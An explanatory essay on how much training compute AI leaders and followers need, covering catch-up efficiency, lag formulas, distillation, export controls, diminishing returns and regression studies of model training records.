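# Leading versus following in AI: how much compute each one needs

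## The claim that matching is cheap and leading is not

AI companies train their models on thousands of specialised chips, and the models have tended to improve as the training has grown. The computing power used to develop or run AI is usually called compute. The developers with the most compute, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also tend to set the frontier, which is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. Followers are developers that reach a capability after someone else has shown it, and they often do so with much less compute.

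OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a training run of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, which was trained with about a fifth as many. GPT-4 scores 126 and V3.2 scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Some people conclude from cases like this that compute decides who leads in AI, but not who can match the leader a year later.

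### What the compute is for

The standard unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Analysts also measure compute in chip-hours or dollars, though the dollar figure falls when chips get cheaper, even if the number of operations stays the same.

A figure such as GPT-4's covers only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to make models, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) builds on an estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Running a finished model for users (inference) also takes compute. OpenAI split its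 compute about evenly in 2025 between R&D and serving around a billion users, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Algorithmic efficiency determines how much compute a developer needs to train a model to a given performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) illustrates this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months. The catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, and for ImageNet it was about 2.5.

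Followers can also draw on the leader's work directly. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the term's original, narrower sense, the student model learns from the teacher's full probabilities over possible outputs, not only from the finished text. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Open-weight models give followers even more, because anyone can download the trained parameters. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, other developers could start from it without paying for its training. The term "diffusion" covers both routes, as well as published papers and researchers who change employers.

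### Three claims, and a gap between them

The argument that matching is cheap runs together three claims:

1. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls quickly.
2. Moving the frontier still takes the most compute.
3. Compute therefore limits who leads, but not who matches the leader a year later.

There is good evidence that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money and compute over time. Training an image classifier to 93% on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, attribute the drop to both cheaper chips and better algorithms. For language models, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, identified the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, an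 exam-style test, after correcting for guessing. The compute needed for such a model fell about 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. But 15% is a low bar, since the best model in their data scored about 85%, and the compute needed to match last year's best score may not fall as steeply.

Meanwhile, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute.

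Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because neither of them mentions how much compute the follower has. Suppose a leader reaches some capability with a final training run of a certain size, and that a follower can at that date afford a run *g* times smaller. Let *e* be the catch-up efficiency and *h* the factor by which the follower's own training compute grows each year. The follower reaches that capability after *t* years, where

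*t* = ln *g* / (ln *e* + ln *h*).

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a figure from earlier work for language models, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. At that rate, a follower with a flat compute budget needs about 27 months to close a tenfold gap. A follower whose budget grows fivefold a year, as the frontier's has, needs between ten and eleven months. Efficiency improves at the same rate for both, but only the second follower matches the leader "a year later". In one year, the first can close a 2.8-fold gap and the second a 14-fold gap. Most of the second follower's progress comes from its own additional compute.

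While the follower is catching up with the old capability, the leader is training something better. If the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, a follower whose compute grows at the same rate stays ten or eleven months behind for as long as both keep up that growth. A follower on a flat budget still eventually matches each of the leader's capabilities, but its lag grows by about seven months every year.

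This arithmetic makes following look easier than it is by assuming that followers get every efficiency gain at once. Leaders keep some of their gains secret, and a training run takes months even for a developer that knows exactly what to do. But the arithmetic may also make following look harder than it is, because it counts only the final run, and most of a leader's money goes on finding out what to run. Denain and Wu point out that if exploration is the main expense, a competitor who learns from the frontier which ideas work could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. They looked for signs of this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found the evidence inconclusive.

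### What counts as matching

People who disagree about whether followers match leaders often mean different things by "match". The least demanding standard is an equal benchmark score. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. By this standard, Moonshot matched OpenAI in under six months. GPT-5 may have taken eleven times as much training compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

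A score has a ceiling, and models' scores get closer together as they approach it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at fixed intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each. That engineer will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to take on the longest task it can manage at a tolerable error rate, and may keep noticing the difference indefinitely. The cheap model can therefore match the expensive one for the first engineer but not for the second.

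Matching a leading model's breadth of ability is harder than matching its score. A developer with little compute can concentrate it on the tests that people watch, and a small distilled model may keep its teacher's mathematical ability but lose much of its factual knowledge. Even in serious measurements, the gap depends on the domain. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months on the general index but by six to seven months in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

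A follower might also have an equally good model but lack the chips to offer it to many people. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. A rival with the same model and a tenth of that capacity could answer about a tenth of the requests. Training with less compute would not remove this limit. The limit also affects research, because a developer that can run more copies of a strong model can use more of them to help develop the next one.

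Finally, matching can mean staying a constant time behind the leader. Chinese models have roughly done this. By Epoch AI's measure, they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. Keeping up with such fast progress is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that compute does not limit followers, because a follower whose compute grew in step with the leader's would show the same pattern.

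A follower's lag behind the leader also doesn't show how long the follower would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind when the leader stops advancing. In this illustrative scenario, the follower takes twelve months to catch up. About four fifths of its progress initially comes from diffusion, which dwindles as there is less left to learn from the leader. Gan assumes both the six and the twelve months, so the scenario shows that lag and catch-up time can differ but is little evidence of how much they differ in practice.

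### Where the disagreement lies

Few people in this debate dispute that the cost of matching an existing AI capability falls over time, or that frontier models are expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues argue that capabilities spread while large investors stay ahead, because the efficiency gain that lets a small developer repeat an old result also lets a large one produce a new one. They allow for exceptions where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because others can catch up once the leader has little left to improve.

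Anson Ho is more doubtful that followers can keep up with much less compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. A shortcut can offset such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, and Ho finds that most shortcuts help both. Distillation is the main exception, but Ho tentatively guesses that the savings probably do not make up for a tenfold gap.

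By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues expect followers to converge on the leader, even followers with small fixed budgets, because returns diminish. Each further multiplication of compute improves a model's prediction of human text by less, so a leader who keeps multiplying compute eventually gains very little. They are unsure whether this holds for newer methods in which models learn by trial and error or from data they generate, and the training data they could find on the gap between small and large models was inconclusive. In the later paper with Fogelson, the same researchers narrowed the prediction. Convergence is certain on measures with a ceiling, but the leader's advantage lasts on most measures without one.

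The dispute therefore depends on whether followers gain more from falling costs than leaders do, and whether capability beyond the follower's is still worth much. The three claims address neither question. Ho's case rests mainly on the first, and the case for convergence rests mainly on the second.

How much compute followers need affects what export controls can achieve. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in May 2026 Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued for tighter limits on their compute and action against distillation to secure an American lead. If followers need compute that they cannot get, such controls deny them a capability for as long as the controls hold. If matching takes little compute, the controls only delay them. Fogelson and colleagues expect delay wherever the capability that matters has a ceiling, and some dangerous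 capabilities may have one. For example, once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement adds little to the harm. Heim and Pilz think delay can still be worthwhile, because governments and leading developers can prepare defences during the critical period between a capability's first appearance and its wide reproduction.

Chip controls slow the growth of the follower's compute, while restrictions on access to the leader's models reduce catch-up efficiency. The access restrictions reduce it only by as much as distillation contributes to it, which is disputed. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say this is not the only explanation for the companies' progress. In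 the arithmetic above, freezing the follower's compute stretched the wait for a given capability from under eleven months to 27. The freeze delays that capability, but it comes close to denying the follower a place near the frontier, because the follower then falls about seven months further behind every year.

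## What models of leaders and followers predict

### Access and performance

When chips get cheaper or algorithms improve, a developer can spend less to reach the same result, or spend the same and get a better one. Pilz and colleagues call the saving the access effect, because more developers can then afford the result. They call the improvement in results the performance effect.

One model treats training as converting money into performance. Chip prices determine how many operations a budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Performance is measured directly, for example by how well an AI system predicts text. Capabilities, such as solving coding problems, depend on performance but can appear abruptly as it rises.

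Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, an example of the access effect. But OpenAI could also use the better chips and algorithms, and it reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4. The performance effect and a bigger budget both widened the gap between the frontier and the developers who could now afford to train a model like GPT-3.

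Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a company on a moderate budget and an individual. All three budgets stay constant, everyone gets every efficiency gain at once, and nobody can use a model that someone else trained. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well past it, and efficiency gains alone never change the order.

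In practice, budgets are not constant, and this favours the leader. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest investors. Some efficiency gains also do not reach everyone. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and their internal teams probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. However, the assumption that nobody can use anyone else's model understates what followers can do, since they can pay for access to a leading model or download an open-weight one.

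The ceilings that let others catch up can be practical as well as technical. If a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed list of commands, its maker gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. Steeply diminishing returns to compute would have a similar effect. But in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small advantage may be worth a great deal. A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, perhaps because they already use its other products.

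This predicts the order in which developers reach a capability, but not when they reach it. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the two effects and made no claim about how steep the curves are.

### From a compute gap to a lag

The formula for how long a follower needs to reach an old capability also gives its lag behind a leader that keeps moving, as long as both developers' compute grows at the same rate. The version below also allows the follower a saving of its own, and it uses these letters:

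- *g* is the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year.
- *a* is the catch-up efficiency.
- *R* is the compute gap, here the leader's training compute divided by the follower's.
- *d* is any extra saving that only followers enjoy, for example from distillation. If *d* is 3, a follower needs a third of the compute that the leader would need for the same capability at the same date.

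Over *L* years, the follower's compute grows by a factor of *g*^*L*, while efficiency gains cut the requirement by a factor of *a*^*L*. Together these must close whatever part of the gap the follower's extra saving leaves, so (*g* × *a*)^*L* = *R*/*d*. The lag in years is therefore

*L* = ln(*R*/*d*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

The first row of the table uses a catch-up efficiency of 3, a tenfold compute gap, no extra saving, and fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute, as reported by Epoch AI. Each later row changes one of these assumptions.

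| Assumptions | Lag |
| --- | --- |
| *g* = 5, *a* = 3, *R* = 10, *d* = 1 | 10 months |
| Followers save an extra factor of three (*d* = 3) | 5 months |
| Catch-up efficiency is higher (*a* = 10) | 7 months |
| The compute gap is a hundredfold (*R* = 100) | 20 months |
| The leader keeps a threefold efficiency advantage to itself (*d* = 1/3) | 15 months |
| Frontier compute grows more slowly (*g* = 2.5) | 14 months |

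The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a tenfold larger gap adds only ten months. This is the strongest argument that matching the leader takes little compute. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute would be less than two years behind, as long as its compute kept growing fivefold a year.

If both developers' compute grows more slowly, the lag lengthens, because the follower reaches an old capability partly by increasing its own compute. Such a slowdown is plausible. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year, and the compute used in training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely.

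If the follower's compute is frozen, the leader's compute advantage grows from tenfold to fiftyfold in the first year, and the follower's lag grows from 10 months to about 17. If the follower can still triple its compute each year, the lag grows by just over two months a year.

Distillation cannot make up for slower compute growth indefinitely. An extra threefold saving shortens the lag by about five months, but only once. If the follower's compute stopped growing when the saving arrived, the leader's growth would cancel the benefit in about eight months. To hold its position with fixed compute, the follower would have to find each year a new fivefold saving that the leader could not use. In practice, a constant lag requires compute that grows as fast as the leader's.

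### Shared gains and double counting

Mertens and colleagues found evidence against the formula's assumption that followers get every efficiency gain immediately. Over the period they studied, improvements shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5, while the amount individual developers needed differed by up to 61-fold. The 61-fold figure compares the two developers furthest apart, so it does not measure the frontier's advantage over its followers. But even a threefold advantage that the leader kept secret would lengthen the lag from 10 months to 15.

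Fogelson and colleagues also point to recent evidence that many algorithmic improvements produce larger efficiency gains for developers with more compute. For example, a method might cut the compute a small developer needs by a factor of two and the compute a large one needs by a factor of five. In their framework, this has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, so a follower would fall behind even if its compute grew as fast as the leader's.

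Researchers can estimate catch-up efficiency by finding the smallest training run that reaches a fixed score each year. If some of those models learned from the outputs of stronger ones, the estimate already includes part of the reduction in compute from distillation, and adding a separate *d* counts that part twice. Someone who took *a* = 3 from such data and added *d* = 3 would predict a lag of five months when the right answer might be closer to ten.

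An observed lag is not enough to determine which values are right. The average lag for Chinese models, seven months, is consistent with a tenfold gap with a catch-up efficiency of 10, a tenfold gap with an efficiency of 3 and an extra twofold saving, or a fivefold gap with an efficiency of 3 and no extra saving. These cases have very different implications for a follower that loses access to the leader's models.

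### Catching a leader that has stopped

In the lag formula, diffusion is hidden inside *a* and *d*. Gan gives it a term of its own. In this model the follower's capability rises at a speed equal to

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The follower's own research depends on its compute and on how much its existing models can help. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month.

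Because diffusion therefore dwindles as the gap narrows, the follower needs longer than its lag to catch a halted leader. In a simplified version, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then,

catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lag, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The catch-up time is twice the lag when *u* is about 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress. In that case, a follower six months behind covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

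In the full version of Gan's model, where compute keeps growing and better AI models speed up research, the diffusion share is 81%. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion alone.

The 81% follows from an assumed lag of six months and an assumed catch-up time of twelve. Both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The diffusion share is therefore a judgement about diffusion expressed as a number, not a measurement. It is also sensitive to the inputs. In the simplified version, with the catch-up time still at twelve months,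 the share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

The model is more informative about what happens without diffusion. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader but stayed six months behind would always need the compute that the leader had six months earlier, which is half of what the leader has now. The lag formula gives the same answer if the compute needed for old capabilities never falls. With *a* = 1, *g* = 4 and *R* = 2, the lag is half a year.

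By contrast, the follower in Gan's main scenario does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Diffusion replaces a nearly thirtyfold increase in compute. This figure too follows from the assumed inputs and does not measure how much compute any real follower has.

Diffusion helps the follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. Once the two are level, the follower can advance only through its own research, which in the main scenario runs at 13% of the speed the leader could reach. The leader normally spends half its compute on capability research. It could cut that share to about 0.9% and still keep the lead, although the follower would come very close. On these assumptions, the follower needs very little compute to match the leader but a great deal to overtake it.

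The model's main weakness for estimating how much compute a follower needs is that its diffusion term doesn't include compute. In the model, a follower with no chips would still close 10.6% of the gap every month. Real followers need compute to train their models on the leader's outputs and to test borrowed algorithms before relying on them. If absorbing the leader's knowledge takes substantial compute, the model understates how much effect chip controls can have.

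Gan also estimates how much restrictions would lengthen the twelve-month catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion extends it to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, extends it to 13.3 months. These cuts differ in size, so the results do not show that restricting diffusion works better. In the simplified version, a 10% cut to either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months.

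Compute matters more if the follower can accumulate it before starting to catch up. Gan considers an agreement under which both countries stop developing stronger models but keep installing chips. A follower that secretly resumes development on the first day needs twelve months to reach the leader's level, while one that waits two years needs less than six months, even though the capability gap has not changed.

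### When AI does the research

A better model can be a tool for research as well as a product of it, so a leader with better models may be able to pull away. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that large investors could deploy more automated workers, and more capable ones, to further improve their chips and algorithms.

Gan includes the effect through a term called research productivity. The speed of progress is this productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed. Productivity rises with the capability of the developer's best AI model. Gan's earlier *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that much AI research is software engineering, so an AI model that can do it speeds up work on its successors.

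The scenario starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes productivity rises tenfold between the two. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first model to the second, and it spends about 15 of those months on the first half of the progress.

A constant lag therefore comes to mean a much larger difference in capability. On a scale where the whole distance is 1, the follower starts 0.06 behind. With Gan's parameter values, it is about 0.65 behind when the leader finishes, because the leader advances so far in the last few months. In time, though, the follower is then only about five months behind, slightly less than at the start. The scale is artificial, but in any period of accelerating progress, a constant lag would correspond to a growing gap in capability, which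 someone tracking only the lag in months would miss.

Two assumptions keep the lag from growing: the follower gets the same research productivity as the leader once its models are equally capable, and diffusion speeds up as the gap widens. The second assumption is doubtful here because a leader that uses its best model mainly for its own research may not release it, and followers cannot easily distil a model they cannot query. If diffusion failed to keep up with the gap, the follower would have to rely on its own slower research, and the lag would grow in months as well.

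*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies and uses one parameter to determine whether the gap in their AI technology tends to shrink or grow. The gap shrinks when diffusion dominates (a negative parameter) and grows when better AI mainly helps its owner build still better AI (a positive one). Sytsma considers cases ranging from a gap that halves in 2.3 years to one that doubles in 1.4 years.

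The positive end of this range rests on Sytsma's guesses that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader. The negative end comes from studies of how quickly ordinary research and development loses its value. Even at the negative end, diffusion is far slower than in Gan's model, where it alone would halve the gap in six and a half months. The two models describe somewhat different things, since Sytsma's covers whole economies over twenty years, but the difference still shows how little anyone knows about the speed of diffusion.

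In Sytsma's model, a lead can also grow without self-improving AI. The leader deploys its AI widely, learns from how people use it, improves the technology and then deploys it more widely still. The gap grows if this cycle is stronger than the forces that spread technology and saturate markets. The leader can also spend its extra income on more hardware. In both cases, compute used to serve customers helps to extend the lead, which a comparison of training runs would not capture. But Sytsma found no historical evidence on the strength of the links between deployment and better technology, and tried values from none to very strong.

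### Diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they ask how much the leader's extra compute is worth. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. Their measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of human text. They use a published relationship between loss and training compute *C*:

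loss = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7.

No amount of compute can lower the 1.7, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the part above 1.7 by 30%, which is a large improvement at first but a very small one when little of that part remains.

The model has two developers that each begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The follower spends $1,000 on every new AI model. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI now reports for growth in frontier training costs. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, and both developers benefit equally.

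By these equations, the difference in loss rises to 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the follower, but its loss has almost reached the floor. The follower keeps improving only because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

This is consistent with the lag formula, which, for the same two developers, puts the follower nearly five years behind after ten years. The performance gap shrinks even as the lag continues to grow, because five years of progress near the floor improves performance very little.

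The result holds only if the follower receives every gain in chips and algorithms without increasing its own spending. Fogelson and colleagues concede that secret improvements at the frontier could substantially slow meek models from catching up. The timing also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, returns diminish more gradually and the leader's advantage peaks after about ten years instead of three.

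Small differences in loss must also mean small differences in capability. Gundlach and colleagues support this by calculating how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The amount grows as the gap closes, from about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) at the peak difference of 0.20 to about 30 at 0.09. A person would need far more, but on this measure the models are still easy to tell apart after ten years.

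Models with similar average loss can also differ in ways that matter. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of human text, so a model that learns its rules may barely lower its average loss. Small differences in reliability compound over tasks with several steps, and Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. They also accept that in competitive games a player with ever more compute might keep extending its lead.

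Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the floor of 1.7 holds for training by trial and error or on generated data. Such training can teach models things that no human text contains, and the floor does not apply to those skills. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The index's scale is arbitrary, so this does not refute diminishing returns, but it gives no sign that the leaders are running out of improvements.

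The argument is stronger for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues use the slowest available estimate of how fast the cost of running a model of a given quality falls, which is ninefold a year. A user whose costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times as large, and a developer would normally train such a model with a hundred times as much compute. They found that the scores of models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best scores overall. This convergence still depends on someone else paying to train the larger model.

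For developers that have to train their own models, Gundlach and colleagues found inconclusive data that used model size as a rough substitute for training compute. The gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing. This is compatible with their theory so far, because the theory predicts that the gap for models with seven billion parameters will be widest around 2027. If the gap is still growing several years after that, it will be strong evidence against the theory.

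## What training records show about compute at and below the frontier

The size, amount of training data and test scores of hundreds of released language models are public. Researchers use these records to estimate how much of a model's performance comes from compute, which helps indicate whether leaders need the most compute. They also estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls over time, which helps indicate how much compute followers can save.

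### Separating compute from method

Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected it for guessing, and asked how well training compute, release date and developer could predict it. Because a score cannot go above 100%, they converted each score *y* into log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which have no upper limit. They then fitted this equation:

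log-odds = constant + *β* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

The coefficient *β* is the gain from ten times as much compute. The period effect covers improvements that reached the whole field, with one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect covers what one company does consistently better or worse than others, which is the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. It includes engineering skill and good data, but also any larger models the company uses as teachers. The model effect is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

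The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other effect by *β* gives the equivalent saving in compute, as a power of ten. The effect for the last period is 0.69 higher than for the first, so a developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to get the same gain from scale alone. This is the 7.5-fold shared saving mentioned earlier, and it works out at roughly 3.4-fold a year. All of it appeared between the first and second periods, although the margins of error leave room for a further gain in the third.

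Nvidia and Microsoft are estimated to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as the baseline group of small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are around 10 times, but they are too uncertain to show whether these companies have any advantage. Among models from the same company, the most efficient tenth get at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth.

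Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. It accounts for 80–90% only among the best models.

### What moved the frontier

To get that figure, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. The equation attributes these changes to its four parts as follows:

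| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |

The increase in compute therefore accounts for more than the whole improvement. The negative model effect means that GPT-4.5 performed less well for its compute, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

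The 5,000-fold increase is doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study's figure of 10^27.6 operations comes from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs up to 2025 at above 10^26, which could be as little as a fortieth of the study's figure. The comparison also starts from Llama 2, which was not at the frontier in 2023. GPT-4 came out a few months earlier and used about 26 times the compute. At the usual fivefold annual growth, frontier compute would have risen about 25-fold in the two years after GPT-4.

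Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that website. The best remaining model was DeepSeek's V3, which by their count used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. More compute still contributed the most, at +1.5 compared with +0.7 for shared progress.

Even this comparison may overstate the role of compute. The researchers calculate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but they seem to have counted all of them. Their figure for V3 is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for the later V3.2. If V3 used about as much compute as V3.2, it used only five times as much as Llama 2, and with the same *β*, compute would explain less than a third of the improvement. The overcount would also make DeepSeek look less efficient in the study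 than it is. But V3 was a follower's model, so the correction is better evidence of how little compute a follower needs to pass an old model than of how leaders advance.

The estimated effect of compute also depends on which models the equation is fitted to. Ten times the compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds among the smaller half of the major developers' models, but only 0.47 among the larger half. If the second estimate is right for models near the frontier, the progress they shared was equivalent to about 50 times the compute, not 7.5 times. Both estimates are uncertain because each half has only 61 models.

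By another measure, compute accounts for less of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their original scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms and data alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, which leaves a little under half of the rise for compute.

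Part of the disagreement may come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left them out because the records do not include the compute these models use while reasoning. When they added ten such models, including OpenAI's o1, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The records therefore support the claim that advancing the frontier takes a lot of compute, but not the more precise claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of the progress there.

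### Modest scores for far less compute

The savings are easier to see below the frontier. The first model from a major developer to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan UL2, trained with 10^23.1 operations. The smallest to do so by the end of the period was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10^21.4. This 50-fold reduction, described earlier, took two years, a rate of about sevenfold a year. Shared progress and the difference between the two developers contributed about equally to the reduction.

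The developer's half of that saving may not be available to everyone. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model of its own and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 operations do not include training the larger model. Microsoft, the other developer with a 60-fold advantage, is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic data. A follower could achieve similar savings only with access to a strong teacher model.

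When Mertens and colleagues include small developers, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. This figure deserves less weight, partly because they did not publish the analysis behind it. Most of their data come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. The smallest model to reach a score is the one most likely to have been trained on similar questions, or to have an error in its recorded compute. Hundreds of entries create many chances for one such model to set the record.

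15% is a low bar, so neither reduction measures how much compute a follower would need to match GPT-4.5 a year after its release. The choice of test seems to matter less. On hard competition mathematics problems, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and compute was again the main factor at the frontier.

### Threefold or sixtyfold a year

Estimates of catch-up efficiency that cover more than one score disagree widely. For some time the standard figure was about threefold a year, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the 2024 study found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and left out everything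 developers do afterwards to make a model useful.

In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI development, published a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher scored models released from March 2023 to September 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell.

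The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in the title. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with an eleventh of the training compute, a rate of about 46-fold a year.

The slopes for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which critics took to mean that the method is unreliable. The 30,000-fold slope begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The slope was so steep because Grok 3 used compute inefficiently, not because of a major discovery that week. But when Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspected outlier, Llama 3.1 405B, the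 average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median did not change.

Other objections are harder to answer by removing models:

- **Training for the tests.** Developers may aim at tests they know others will use. Scher's index includes many recent tests of agents, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023.
- **Contamination.** Test questions spread across the internet over time and end up in training data, which raises the scores of later models without making them more capable.
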